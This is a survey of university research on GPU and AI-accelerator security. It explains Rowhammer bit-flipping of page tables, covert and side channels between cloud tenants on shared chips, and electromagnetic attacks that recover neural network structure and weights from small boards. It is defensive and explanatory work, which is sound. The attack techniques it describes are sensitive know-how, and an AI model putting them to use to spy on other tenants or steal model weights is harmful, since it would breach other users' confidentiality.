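# University Security Research on GPUs and AI Accelerators

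## Graphics processors, who shares them, and what outsiders can see

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs the same operation on many pieces of data at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images. Developers now train and run most AI models on GPUs or other accelerators, which are chips that speed up AI computation. These chips are expensive, so cloud companies often let several customers, called tenants, share a machine or even a single chip.

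University security researchers test whether the hardware keeps those tenants apart. They have found ways for one program to spy on another and ways to deliberately flip bits in a GPU's memory. They have also forged some of the guarantees that NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, offers to customers who do not trust the operator of the machine. The findings also matter outside the cloud business, because some proposals for AI laws and treaties would have chips report on their own use, and those reports can be trusted only if the chips are secure.

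### From the host computer to the memory cells

A GPU does not start work by itself. As NVIDIA's *Programming Model* explains, a program written for CUDA, the company's programming system, always begins on the host, meaning the computer's ordinary processor (CPU) and the memory attached to it. The host copies data to the GPU and then launches a function there, which NVIDIA calls a kernel. (Operating systems have a kernel too, their most privileged core. The two share only the name.)

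A program reaches the GPU through the driver, which has two parts. Libraries such as CUDA run with the program's limited rights, while the kernel-mode driver runs inside the operating system with full rights. According to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, the kernel-mode driver allocates GPU memory, submits commands to the chip and decides which memory each program may touch. A small control processor on the chip, with its own firmware, helps manage the hardware.

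One kernel can consist of millions of threads. The GPU sorts them into blocks and sends each block to one of its tens or hundreds of multiprocessors. Within a block, threads run in groups of 32 called warps, and all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction together. When a thread needs data, the GPU first checks the L1 cache, a small, fast store inside the multiprocessor, and then the larger L2 cache, which all the multiprocessors share. If neither cache holds the data, a memory controller fetches it from the memory chips. This takes longer, and a program can measure the delay, so it may be able to detect another program through any cache they share.

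GPU memory is DRAM, which holds each bit as a charge in a tiny cell. Consumer and workstation cards use a type called GDDR, and most data-centre AI chips use HBM, which is stacked beside the processor. According to *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same Toronto group, each GDDR6 chip has 16 banks, and each bank has thousands of rows. To read any data, the memory controller must open a whole row and copy it into a buffer. The cells leak charge, so the controller must refresh every row at least once every 32 milliseconds. Opening a row repeatedly drains a little charge from the rows next to it. Rowhammer attacks exploit this by opening neighbouring rows so often that a bit in between flips before the next refresh.

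Results from one type of memory may not apply to another. Both Toronto studies used GDDR6 cards, and *GPUBreach* excluded HBM server chips because nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on them. Results also depend on whether the card uses error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair one flipped bit and detect two. Lin and colleagues report that ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and capacity by about 6% on GDDR cards, and they found two cloud providers that left it off by default. The provider that rented out three of the four card models in *GPUThor* gave customers no way to turn it on.

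Programs use only virtual addresses, which a page table translates into the physical addresses of these rows. NVIDIA's *Pascal MMU Format Changes* describes the steps for an older generation of chips. A virtual address has 49 bits. The top 2 bits pick an entry in a first table, and that entry points to a second table. The next 9 bits pick an entry there, and the following groups of 9, 8 and 9 bits each do the same one level further down. The last entry gives the physical location of a 4-kilobyte page, and the remaining 12 bits pick the byte within it. The last entry also includes a bit that forbids writing, a bit that reserves the page for privileged requests, and two bits that record whether the page is in this GPU's memory, another GPU's or the host's.

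A program can access only the pages listed in its own page table, which keeps programs out of each other's memory. Only the privileged driver is supposed to edit the table. But on NVIDIA's chips, page tables are stored in the same GPU memory as programs' data. If an attacker can flip a bit in an entry's address field, the program's next read through that entry goes to a different physical page, and the hardware treats the access as legitimate.

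A GPU can also read and write host memory without the CPU's help. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page describes this ability as the greatest risk that a device poses to the whole system. Hardware called the IOMMU protects the host by limiting which parts of its memory a device can reach. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes one version of how the GPU and IOMMU interact. The GPU sends a virtual address, the IOMMU looks it up in the host's page tables and returns a physical address, and the GPU stores the result to avoid repeating the request.

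The IOMMU's protection has gaps. According to the Linux documentation, devices inside one enclosure may pass traffic to each other without it reaching the IOMMU. The IOMMU also controls only where a device may write, not what it writes. The driver has to leave some of its own host memory open to the GPU, and *GPUBreach* took over the host by corrupting data in that memory with the IOMMU switched on.

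### Ways of sharing a chip

The simplest arrangement is not to share the GPU. Kubernetes, the software that many clouds use to place programs on machines, allocates GPUs in whole numbers, so even a small job occupies an entire chip. An operator can also assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The tenant then shares the chip with no one, but still depends on the host machine and its operator. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* calls whole-chip allocation inefficient and potentially costly, and describes three alternatives.

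With time-slicing, programs take turns on the full chip. Vendors describe its safety differently. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that it provides no memory or fault isolation, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* says it does not isolate memory or computation. Google says it provides separate address spaces and error isolation, both in software. NVIDIA and Google contradict each other on errors, but Google's account of addresses fits the hardware better, since every process has its own page tables whether or not it takes turns. Time-slicing does not physically divide the chip or, as Google acknowledges, cap how much memory one tenant may take. The NVIDIA and AWS warnings about isolation probably refer to these gaps.

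NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run on a GPU at the same time, and kernels from different programs may even share a multiprocessor. On chips older than the Volta generation, all MPS programs shared one address space, so a stray read could return another program's data without raising an error, according to NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* (2025). Later chips give each program its own address space, but *GPU Concurrency* (Searles, 2021) notes that they do not guarantee each program a share of memory bandwidth. A fatal fault in one program also still brings down every other program on the same GPU, according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*.

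In the 2025 manual, NVIDIA recommended MPS only for cooperating processes that act as one application. The current version drops that advice, though Google still describes MPS as best for cooperating processes. By default, an MPS server accepts programs from a single user. An operator can turn on a multi-user mode that lets strangers share a chip, but NVIDIA describes this as "dropping isolation between users".

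Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is the strictest of the three. It splits one chip into as many as seven partitions, and NVIDIA states that each has its own path through the memory system, with separate L2 cache banks, memory controllers and address lines to the DRAM. One tenant can thrash its own cache without slowing another. However, the partitions still share some hardware. *PAGE404*, from the University of California, Riverside, and George Mason University, examined NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, a module that joins a CPU to a GPU with HBM. The module's hardware counts how often the GPU touches each region of host memory, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all the partitions share one pool of counters.

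Tenants can also share software. On Grace Hopper, each tenant gets a MIG partition inside a container, which isolates a program but runs it on the host's operating system. All the containers use the same kernel-mode driver. NVIDIA's vGPU product gives each virtual machine its own guest driver, but it does not run on Arm-based machines like Grace Hopper. Tenants described as isolated may therefore have separate caches but still queue for the same driver.

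### What counts as an attack

An attack is defined by what the attacker can do at the start, what the attacker gains, and which security boundary the attack crosses. In *GPUBreach*, the attacker can run ordinary CUDA code, without administrator rights, on a GDDR6 card with ECC off. The attacker gets past the page table to gain free access to all of the GPU's memory, then crosses from the GPU to the host and takes control of the whole computer. In *PAGE404*, the attacker has a separate MIG partition and gains only hints about a neighbour's work, such as which language model it is running. That is a far smaller gain, but the attack crosses a boundary that NVIDIA sells as hardware isolation.

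A product's threat model is the list of attackers and attacks that its maker promises it will withstand. In research papers, the term means the attacker that the researchers assume, which may differ from the maker's list. NVIDIA told the *PAGE404* team that it did not consider the leak a security issue, because the information is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers replied that their attack does not need tenants to share NVLink. The two sides disagreed about what NVIDIA had promised the product would withstand, but neither disputed the measurements.

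Four attackers matter in this field, and they differ mainly in how much of the machine they control.

The weakest attacker is a program running on the same chip. It belongs to a customer with a time slice or to an ordinary workstation user, and it can do only what the driver allows any program to do.

An attacker on the same machine as its victim may have a GPU partition or a whole GPU to itself. It can then reach the victim only through resources the two still share, such as the driver, host memory or a pool of counters that designers overlooked.

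The machine's operator is a cloud company, a rogue employee or an intruder who has taken over the company's systems. Page tables and the IOMMU don't stop the operator, who controls the operating system and driver that set them up. Confidential computing is meant to protect against such an operator by running code in a hardware-protected area that even the operator is not supposed to read or alter. NVIDIA advertises it for MIG partitions on its Hopper and Blackwell chips.

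An attacker who owns the chip and has tools and time can open the server, attach probes, swap parts and keep trying for months unobserved. The target is usually something inside the chip, such as the secret key it uses to sign statements about its identity and software. If a treaty relied on chips to report on their owners, the party under inspection would be this kind of attacker.

An attack that works for a weak attacker also works for a stronger one. A cloud operator can run any program that a tenant can, so both can exploit a flaw that needs only ordinary code. The reverse is not always true. Extracting a key with laboratory equipment, for example, does not by itself give a cloud customer access to another customer's data. A product can also fail against an attacker that the vendor never promised to stop. The vendor may not be obliged to fix the flaw, but users who need protection from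 that attacker still don't have it.

### What outsiders can read

Researchers study these systems partly from published material and partly by experiment. In May 2022 NVIDIA released the source code of its kernel-mode driver for Linux. Two years later it made the open version the default, and Grace Hopper and Blackwell systems require it. NVIDIA's public collection of hardware documents, *open-gpu-doc*, covers some of the chips' interfaces. But the volunteers who write independent drivers work from "a mix of official and reverse-engineered sources", according to Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*.

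NVIDIA's 2022 open driver release left the CUDA libraries closed. It did not open the control processor's firmware either, according to Spiria's *Nvidia frees its Linux drivers* (2022), a news brief from a software company. In its announcement, NVIDIA said only that the open driver works with the same firmware as the closed one. Outsiders can therefore read the code that sends commands to the chip's control processor, but not the firmware that carries them out.

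Much of the memory system is undocumented as well. The published format describes page-table entries but not where the driver puts the tables. *GPUBreach* had to patch the open driver to print their locations, and found that the first tables lie far from user data while later ones land among it, as the attack required. NVIDIA has not documented how the L2 cache and the memory controllers merge requests, so *GPUThor* inferred this from measurements. For the ECC layout, Lin and colleagues rely on earlier reverse engineering, which suggests 2 bytes of check data for every 32 bytes stored.

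This preparation often requires more access than the attack itself. A researcher can modify the driver on one machine, learn how that model of chip behaves, and then attack another machine with the same model without special privileges. Secrecy about the design makes the preparation harder for honest testers as much as for attackers. Testers have to infer how the chip works from the particular cards they could buy or rent.

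Throughout this field, it therefore matters both what outsiders have broken and what they have never been able to test. The lack of a known attack on something outsiders could not test is poor evidence that it is safe.

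## Side channels and covert channels between programs on shared GPUs

A program can sometimes learn about another program on the same GPU without bypassing the page table. The simplest way is to read data the other program left in memory. When a program ends, the driver reassigns its memory to another program. If nothing clears the memory first, the new program can read the old contents, known as leftover data. The attacker gets the victim's actual bytes without having to infer them from measurements. The vendor can prevent this by clearing memory before reassigning it.

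A covert channel requires two cooperating programs. Suppose a company runs a software library on confidential data with all network connections blocked, and the library contains hostile code. The code can read the data but cannot send it over the network. If the code can put load on hardware that an outside program also uses, and that program can measure the load, the two can exchange messages that a firewall cannot detect.

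In a side channel, the victim does not cooperate. Its ordinary work affects the shared hardware, and the attacker infers a secret from the effect. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, list what such an attack needs when it relies on timing: a program whose work depends on the secret, a hardware effect that makes the dependence observable, and a method for working back from the measurements to the secret. (Attackers can also recover details of AI models from a chip's physical emissions, but the attacks in this section need only software.)

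The same hardware effect can support both side channels and covert channels. A covert channel is usually easier to build because the sender can choose the signal that works best, while a side channel depends on what the victim happens to do.

Lee and colleagues showed in 2014 that leftover data was a practical problem on GPUs. NVIDIA's and AMD's chips did not clear memory before allocating it to a program, and the Chromium and Firefox browsers left images of web pages there, so another program could work out which pages the user had visited. In 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf showed in LeftoverLocals that on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, one program could read what another had left in the small, fast memory inside the cores. On an AMD card, this was enough to reconstruct a language model's answers.

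Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, credit Naghibijouybari and colleagues with two early steps. In 2017, Naghibijouybari's group built covert channels from competition for hardware inside one GPU. In 2018, the group used side channels to identify websites, track a user's activity and extract secrets about neural networks.

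### How a delay carries information

Most of these attacks exploit contention, in which two programs compete for the same hardware and at least one of them slows down. In a covert channel that uses a cache, the receiver first fills part of the cache with its own data. To send a 1, the sender loads data that the cache has to put in the same place, which pushes the receiver's data out. To send a 0, the sender does nothing. The receiver then reads its data again. A slow read means 1, because the data has to come from memory, and a fast read means 0.

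An address-translation buffer, or TLB, leaks in the same way. It stores recent page-table lookups, and if the neighbour pushes out a program's entries, that program must wait for the hardware to look them up again. A link such as PCIe, the standard connection between a GPU and its host, leaks without storing anything, because one program's traffic delays the other's. The delay reveals when the neighbour is active and roughly how much data it is moving.

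Song and colleagues, from universities in Australia and Singapore, measured how much a program on one GPU can delay another GPU's reads from host memory. Their receiver runs on one GPU and repeatedly reads its own buffer in host memory. On a server with two processors, a read took 845 nanoseconds when a program on a different GPU was idle, and 1,181 nanoseconds when that program wrote heavily to memory through the same memory controller. The receiver can set a threshold halfway between the two, at 1,013 nanoseconds, and count any slower read as a 1.

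Suppose the sender and receiver use 50-millisecond time slots, with one bit per slot, and the receiver takes the median of its readings in each slot. In invented numbers, the medians for eight slots are 1,190, 850, 1,170, 1,180, 840, 860, 990 and 850 nanoseconds, which the receiver records as 10110000. If the sender sent 10110010, the seventh bit is wrong, perhaps because the sender's writes started late. The error rate for these eight bits is 12.5%, at 20 bits per second.

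The actual channel did better, and Song and colleagues sent 512 random bits at 20 bits per second without an error, though three later runs had 1% to 2% of bits wrong. The receiver did no better than chance until it had calibrated its threshold on a short run of known bits. Sending faster leaves fewer readings for each bit. The sender's writes slow the receiver to about 340 readings per second, which allows 17 readings in the 50-millisecond slot used at 20 bits per second but only three in the 10-millisecond slot used at 100 bits per second. At that higher rate, about 9% of the bits were wrong.

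Channel capacity combines speed and errors in one number. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, calculate it as

C = R × (1 − H(e)), with H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

where R is the raw speed and e is the share of wrong bits. With no errors, H is 0 and the capacity equals the raw speed. If half the bits are wrong, the receiver might as well toss a coin, so H is 1 and the capacity is 0. For the host-memory channel at 100 bits per second with 9% errors, H is about 0.44 and the capacity about 56 bits per second. At 50 bits per second, where Song and colleagues measured 0.5% errors, the capacity is about 48. Doubling the speed therefore gains less than a fifth, and only if the two programs spend many of their bits on error correction.

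At 20 bits per second, a channel takes 6.4 seconds to send a 128-bit encryption key and more than twelve years to send a gigabyte. A slow channel can therefore be a serious threat to keys and passwords but useless for stealing a large model.

### Programs on the same multiprocessor

Channels are fastest when programs share the most hardware. Two programs running under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) may share a multiprocessor, where almost every memory instruction passes through one load/store unit. Han and Talbot, at the University of Luxembourg, worked out the timing of this unit on three generations of NVIDIA chips.

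The memory behind the unit has 32 banks. If the threads of one warp request n different words in the same bank, the unit makes n passes. Han and Talbot found that each extra pass adds exactly two clock cycles, so a conflict of n words adds 2(n − 1) cycles, or 62 in the worst case. One type of load on the oldest chip, the V100, was an exception. The unit also has four small circuits that check whether data is in the L1 cache, and these handle only one instruction at a time for the whole multiprocessor.

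Han and Talbot used both bottlenecks to build a covert channel between separate processes under MPS. It carried 20 million bits per second on the V100 and 44 million on the H100, where sending a gigabyte takes about three minutes.

Han and Talbot also recovered a complete key for AES, a standard cipher, from either bottleneck. In the software they attacked, the last round of encryption looks up entries in a table, and the key determines which ones. In attacks of this kind, the attacker tries all 256 values of a key byte, predicts how long the lookups would take for each, and keeps the value whose predictions best fit the measured times. But they timed the encryption program directly instead of measuring delays in another program running beside it, so the result does not show one tenant stealing another's key.

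The load/store unit can also fail to share time fairly. When it is full, it gives priority to loads from work that started earlier, so a warp that always has another load ready can starve its neighbours. In the worst cases Han and Talbot measured, a neighbour's matrix multiplication ran 563 times slower on the H100 and 750 times slower on the A100.

Programs can also leak information through parts of the chip outside its compute cores. In *Veiled Pathways*, from 2024, Miao and colleagues built channels from the way a GPU adjusts its memory clock speed to demand. Giving each tenant separate memory does not close such a channel if they all share the clock. They also found leaks under MPS through the engines that decode video and JPEG images. Time-slicing also leaks information, because a program can estimate how long its neighbour's turns lasted, and the pattern depends on what the neighbour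 is running.

All of this is consistent with what NVIDIA promises for MPS and time-slicing, since the company warns that isolation is weak in both. The harder case is the sharing arrangement that NVIDIA does sell as isolated.

### What a hardware partition leaves shared

NVIDIA advertises that workloads in different Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) partitions run "separate and isolated", and according to Gu and colleagues, its confidential computing documents list cache attacks as mitigated. The cache partitions work as designed. Gu and colleagues tried to evict one partition's data from the L2 cache by running code in another partition, and could not. The known leaks all come from something the partitioning does not cover.

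The translation lookaside buffer (TLB) was the first shared component known to leak information between MIG partitions. On Ampere chips, the first generation with MIG, all partitions shared the last level of the TLB. An attacker could use it to identify an image-recognition network in another partition, but only while that network was loading. NVIDIA says it closed this leak in the next generation, Hopper. All partitions still share the PCIe connection to the host, but this connection reveals little about a model that fits in GPU memory and is only answering queries.

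Gu and colleagues then found a leak in the partitioned cache itself. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. On an H100, they ran a program that only counted, and NVIDIA's performance profiler attributed tens of thousands of barrier requests to it whenever a program in another partition was launching kernels. Barriers in one partition evidently trigger work in the cache of every partition. Ordinary tenants often cannot use the profiler, so the researchers looked for an effect on timing and found that one type of load became about 0.7% slower, which was steady enough to detect.

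Each kernel launch triggers barriers, so the attacker can track the timing of a neighbour's launches. A language model makes many launches; GPT-Neo, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, needed about 19,000 for one answer. The timing differs between models, and a classifier told 20 models apart with an F1 score of 94%, a measure that combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), the attacker could also determine the exact length in 97.4% of cases.

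The length attack requires the victim to process one request at a time. If several run together, the attacker sees a mixture of lengths and cannot match them to requests. Gu and colleagues argue that a tenant who rents only part of a GPU will often process requests one at a time, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

The barriers carried at most 1,570 bits per second as a covert channel. Capacity fell to between 770 and 930 bits per second when two other programs were also launching kernels. The covert channel still worked on Ampere chips, but kernel launches did not trigger barriers there, so the attacks on language models failed.

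On Grace Hopper, Nazaraliyev and colleagues exploited the pool of access counters that all partitions share. These count how often the GPU accesses each region of host memory, and after 256 accesses the driver moves the region's data into GPU memory. The chip has only 256 counters, in eight groups of 32. If a neighbour accesses enough regions, it pushes out the attacker's counter, and the driver fails to move the attacker's data when it should. A covert channel using this effect carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, and 15,500 with about 5% errors when the sender and receiver used two groups at once.

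The driver is a separate source of leakage because it handles data transfer requests one at a time, so another program's transfers delay the attacker's. A covert channel built on this delay was nearly as fast but worked in only about half of the runs. The delay was more useful as a side channel. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used it to identify language models and to estimate how many tokens one of them had processed, with an average error of 4.6.

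They could even tell which of 25 standard CPU benchmarks a tenant was running, with up to 89% accuracy, when that tenant was not using the GPU. They attribute the delay to a lock that protects a process's map of its own memory, but in Linux, separate tenants' processes do not normally share this lock, so the delay probably has another cause.

Giving each tenant a separate driver, as NVIDIA's vGPU product does, may not solve the problem, because all the guest drivers still depend on one manager on the host. Nazaraliyev and colleagues warn that the delays may reappear there, though they did not test this.

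When Gu and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody outside NVIDIA had tested the strictest configuration, MIG with confidential computing. NVIDIA already advertised this configuration but had not released its driver.

### Between separate GPUs

A tenant with a whole GPU can still be attacked from another GPU in the same machine. In *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), Dutta and colleagues demonstrated this on NVIDIA's DGX servers, where fast NVLink connections let a program on one GPU read memory attached to another. These reads go through the L2 cache of the GPU that owns the memory, so the attacker can compete for cache space on a GPU where it runs no code. Using a separate GPU even helps the attacker, because its own activity does not disturb the cache it is watching.

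*NVBleed* (2025) used traffic on NVLink itself as a covert channel between GPUs, sending 70,590 bits per second with a 4.78% error rate. It also used the link's performance counters to infer what other programs were doing. The leak worked across virtual machines on Google's cloud, where one attack reached an F1 score above 88%. This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's reply to Nazaraliyev and colleagues that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, but the Google machines used V100 chips, and cloud companies may have changed their practice since then.

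Song and colleagues found a channel that doesn't need NVLink. Two GPUs in one server usually reach host memory through the same controller, even if each has its own IOMMU, the hardware that limits which host memory a device can use. Each IOMMU's page tables are also in host memory. A GPU that writes to many different pages forces its IOMMU to look up many addresses, and these lookups probably compete with the other GPU's reads.

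Two tests support this explanation. In the first, a neighbour transferring data at a fixed 4 gigabytes per second delayed the attacker's reads by about 80 nanoseconds when it wrote to a large region of memory, but did not slow them when it kept reusing a small region. In the second, the researchers switched off the IOMMU on their workstation, and a delay of more than 70 nanoseconds disappeared until they switched it back on. They did not observe the lookups directly, and could not repeat the second test on the other two machines.

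The channel revealed the length of a language model's answers almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99) if the attacker could tell where one answer stopped and the next began. That worked in six of nine fresh runs of three larger models. Song and colleagues had fixed the answer lengths in advance, and the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80 when they didn't. They also tried to detect refusals, which tend to be short. This worked in two of three runs with Qwen2.5-14B but failed with Mistral-7B, which answered the forbidden questions at full length.

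They also attacked an unmodified serving system of the kind that companies use, built on the open-source programs vLLM and LMCache. Detection never rose above chance in any of the four configurations they tried. The system sends data to host memory in short bursts, whereas the victims that leaked information had written to it steadily. The attack mainly threatens people who run a model too large for their GPU and keep part of it in host memory.

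### Protections that leak

The IOMMU protects the host from the GPU, but here it also creates the signal that the channel uses. An operator could close the channel by turning off the IOMMU, but the host would lose that protection.

A defence against Rowhammer, the deliberate flipping of bits in memory, can also leak information between programs. The GDDR6 standard includes refresh management, which tracks how heavily programs use each bank of memory and triggers extra refreshes when the activity becomes dangerous. In some circumstances, it blocks the whole bank until the next refresh. Any other program that uses the bank has to wait, and can infer from the delay that another program has been using it heavily. Researchers have shown that this creates both covert channels and side channels.

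The flaw is hard to avoid because a defence that reacts to activity in shared hardware usually takes time that someone else can measure. The HBM3 standard for data-centre memory also includes refresh management, but that alone does not prove that HBM chips leak in the same way.

### Defences and what they cost

Partitioning addresses the underlying cause, shared hardware, but it protects only the components that designers thought to partition. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each MIG partition its own access counters. A chip has eight groups of counters and at most seven partitions, so there are enough groups, but NVIDIA would have to change how the hardware assigns memory to them. Partitioning also fixes each tenant's share in advance. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) notes that an operator cannot change the MIG layout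 while programs are running, so if one tenant needs less than expected, another cannot use the rest.

Adding noise hides the signal while leaving the hardware shared. A victim could pay for a second partition and issue barriers there at random. It could instead put the barriers in its own program, but barriers slow memory access far more within their own partition than in others. Gu and colleagues also suggest combining many short kernels into a few long ones, but this takes a lot of engineering, and NVIDIA's closed libraries rely on short kernels.

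Song and colleagues defended against the host-memory channel by making the victim program access a constant amount of memory regardless of what it was doing. With 64 megabytes of padding, an attacker who retrained on the disguised traffic was still right 70% of the time, but with 256 megabytes the attacker could only guess. They did not measure the defense's effect on speed or energy use, and do not claim that it is small.

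Operators can also look for attackers by watching NVLink traffic and cache use through the hardware's performance counters, as *Spy in the GPU-box* suggests. With MIG, each partition has its own counters, so a tenant cannot see an attacker in another partition, and only the host could watch all the partitions. Blocking tenants from reading the counters is a common precaution, but it does not stop a program from timing its own memory reads.

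Giving each tenant a whole GPU removes the channels inside the chip but leaves those through NVLink and host memory. In the two-processor server, putting the tenants on separate memory controllers cut the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. But that server has only two sockets, so few tenants who distrust each other can share it this way, however many GPUs it holds. Giving each tenant a whole machine closes every channel described here, but it means paying for chips that are often idle.

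### How far to trust the numbers

If the reported speeds are accurate, the fastest of these covert channels is about two million times as fast as the slowest. A gap that large surely reflects the hardware, since one pair of programs shares a multiprocessor and the other shares only the host's memory. Smaller differences in speed may not be meaningful.

Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and Geimer (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, reviewed 83 papers on hardware side channels published at leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. They checked each paper for 19 kinds of flaw in its attack measurements and found an average of 5.72 per paper. The survey covers hardware side channels in general and ends before the newest GPU studies, but several of its criticisms apply to them.

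Papers define error rate differently. Suppose the sender transmits 10110010, and the receiver misses the first bit and records 0110010. Compared position by position, five of the seven received bits are wrong. The edit distance, which also counts missing and extra bits, is one. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used edit distance, while the capacity formula in *Behind Bars* assumes that bits can flip but never go missing. The rates of 8,500 bits per second for the access counters and 1,570 for the barriers therefore do not show that the access counters leak five times as fast.

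Fayolle and colleagues also object to testing new attacks on old encryption software known to be weak. Han and Talbot's AES attack is an example. It strongly suggests that the load/store unit's timing is precise enough to expose a key, but does little to show that current encryption software is in danger.

Their complaint about tightly controlled experiments matters most for attacks on language models. In both MIG studies, the classifier chose among 20 models it had already seen, while a real neighbour might run something else. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also trained a classifier on one cloud's machine and tested it on another's, with different driver versions. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 94% for their best classifier on a single machine. Guessing would give 5%, so the fingerprint is real, but an attacker who cannot train on the victim's own machine should expect accuracy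 closer to 72%.

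## Leaks from other AI accelerators and from physical emissions

An attacker who can get close to a chip can measure its electromagnetic emissions and power use, both of which vary with what the chip is computing. University groups have used such measurements to copy parts of neural networks from small boards made by Google and NVIDIA. Researchers have also found leaks in chips from Intel, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm that can be exploited with software alone. Many of these chips are far smaller than the accelerators that train large AI models, so the results may not apply to those accelerators.

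### How emissions reveal a computation

A chip draws a small pulse of current when one of its bits changes. If many bits change at once, the chip briefly uses more power and its electromagnetic field changes more sharply. An attacker can hold a probe near the chip and record the field with an oscilloscope, which measures a signal up to billions of times per second. Researchers call one recording a trace. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) dates these attacks to the 1990s, when they targeted smartcards.

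A single trace can reveal a neural network's structure because the chip runs the network's layers in order, and each layer produces a stretch of signal whose length and shape depend on the layer's type and size.

The weights, which are the numbers a network learns in training, are much harder to recover. To use them, the chip multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total:

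new total = old total + w × x,

where w is the weight and x is the input. The attacker knows x and finds w by the same kind of guessing as in the AES attack described earlier. Here, the attacker predicts how many bits would change when the chip overwrites the old total with the new one.

Suppose the old total is 12, or 01100 in binary. If the weight is 2, an input of 3 gives 18 (10010), which changes four bits, and an input of 5 gives 22 (10110), which changes three. If the weight is 1, an input of 3 gives 15 (01111), which changes two bits, and an input of 5 gives 17 (10001), which changes four. A stronger signal for the input of 3 than for the input of 5 therefore points to a weight of 2.

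The probe also picks up everything else the chip is doing, so the attacker may need millions of traces. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites signal-to-noise ratios below 0.001 on small devices, and GPUs are even harder to measure because thousands of threads overlap. Most attacks therefore use a near-field probe, which has to sit almost on top of the chip or its power circuit. Researchers often remove the fan and heat sink to get close enough.

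### Copying networks from small boards

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) at North Carolina State University recovered the structure of neural networks running on Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator that uses about 2 watts. They used a Coral Dev board, a motorised probe station and a high-end oscilloscope.

Earlier attacks trained a classifier on known networks and failed on unfamiliar ones. TPUXtract instead works out the network one layer at a time. The attacker runs each of a layer's roughly 5,500 possible configurations on the board, records a single trace of each, and keeps the configuration whose trace best matches the victim's. The attacker then fixes that layer and searches for the next. Searching two layers in turn takes about 11,000 trials, compared with about 30 million if they were searched together.

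Kurian and colleagues tested 18 image-processing models with 28 to 242 layers, and the average accuracy was 99.91%. Each layer took about three hours, so the smallest model would take about three and a half days and the largest about a month.

In 17 of the models, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers. The researchers calculated the accuracy figure on the assumption that the attacker would guess these connections correctly. They also assumed that the attacker could load other models onto the same device. The attack does not recover the models' weights.

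In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as cameras and drones. They already knew the structure of the network, a version of the image-recognition model EfficientNet. They placed a near-field probe between capacitors beside the chip and took 10 billion samples per second.

On the Jetson Nano, the attack recovered 9,564 of the network's millions of parameters, all from the first two layers. It needed up to 20 million traces, which took ten days to collect. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, it recovered 316 parameters from the first layer, using up to 3 million traces collected in a day.

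The attack on the Orin Nano stopped there because, in later layers, one instruction combines four weights. The attacker has to guess all four together, which raises the number of possibilities from 256 to about 4.3 billion. Horvath and colleagues could not extract a whole model from either board with the computers they had, but they think a well-funded company or state could.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. That advice does not help a company that sells its model inside a camera, because the buyer has the device. Randomizing the order of the multiplications would make the attack harder but slow the chip. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes a way to add side-channel protection to Edge TPUs.

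### What changes on a large chip

The Jetson Nano's GPU has one multiprocessor and the Orin Nano's has eight, while a data-centre GPU can have more than a hundred working at once. Horvath and colleagues suggest scanning each multiprocessor and using several probes in parallel, but did not try this. Cooling is another obstacle, since data-centre GPUs can draw hundreds of watts. *Kraken* (2026) warns that placing a probe over a GPU risks overheating it and making it shut down.

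Data-centre chips also tend to process many inputs together. This made little difference on the Orin Nano, where a batch of 16 inputs raised the number of traces needed from about 300,000 to 500,000. But a GPU that small processes much of the batch in sequence. A larger one would process more inputs at once, and their signals would overlap.

Extracting one weight from the Orin Nano's traces took about five minutes of computing. At that rate, extracting a 70-billion-weight language model would take ten thousand machines more than 60 years. A better method could be much faster, but these results give no evidence that an attacker could copy a large model's weights this way.

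A network's structure is a more realistic target. According to Kurian and colleagues, a 2022 study by Maia and colleagues recovered the structure of networks from full-size NVIDIA graphics cards, including the Titan V.

*Kraken* also describes an attack that uses far-field radiation from a GPU running a language model. An antenna can pick up this radiation without a probe on the chip. The victim has adapted a public model by training a small set of extra weights, known as LoRA weights. The attacker identifies the public model and then tries to extract only the LoRA weights. If the victim had built its own model, the attacker would need all of its weights, so the attack is a greater threat to companies that adapt open models than to the leading AI labs.

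### Power leaks that need only software

Some processors report their own power use, so an attacker can measure it without a probe. *DeepTheft* (2023) used these readings from CPUs to identify the structure of neural networks. Some types of Amazon cloud machine exposed the readings to customers. Operators can block this attack by restricting access to the readings.

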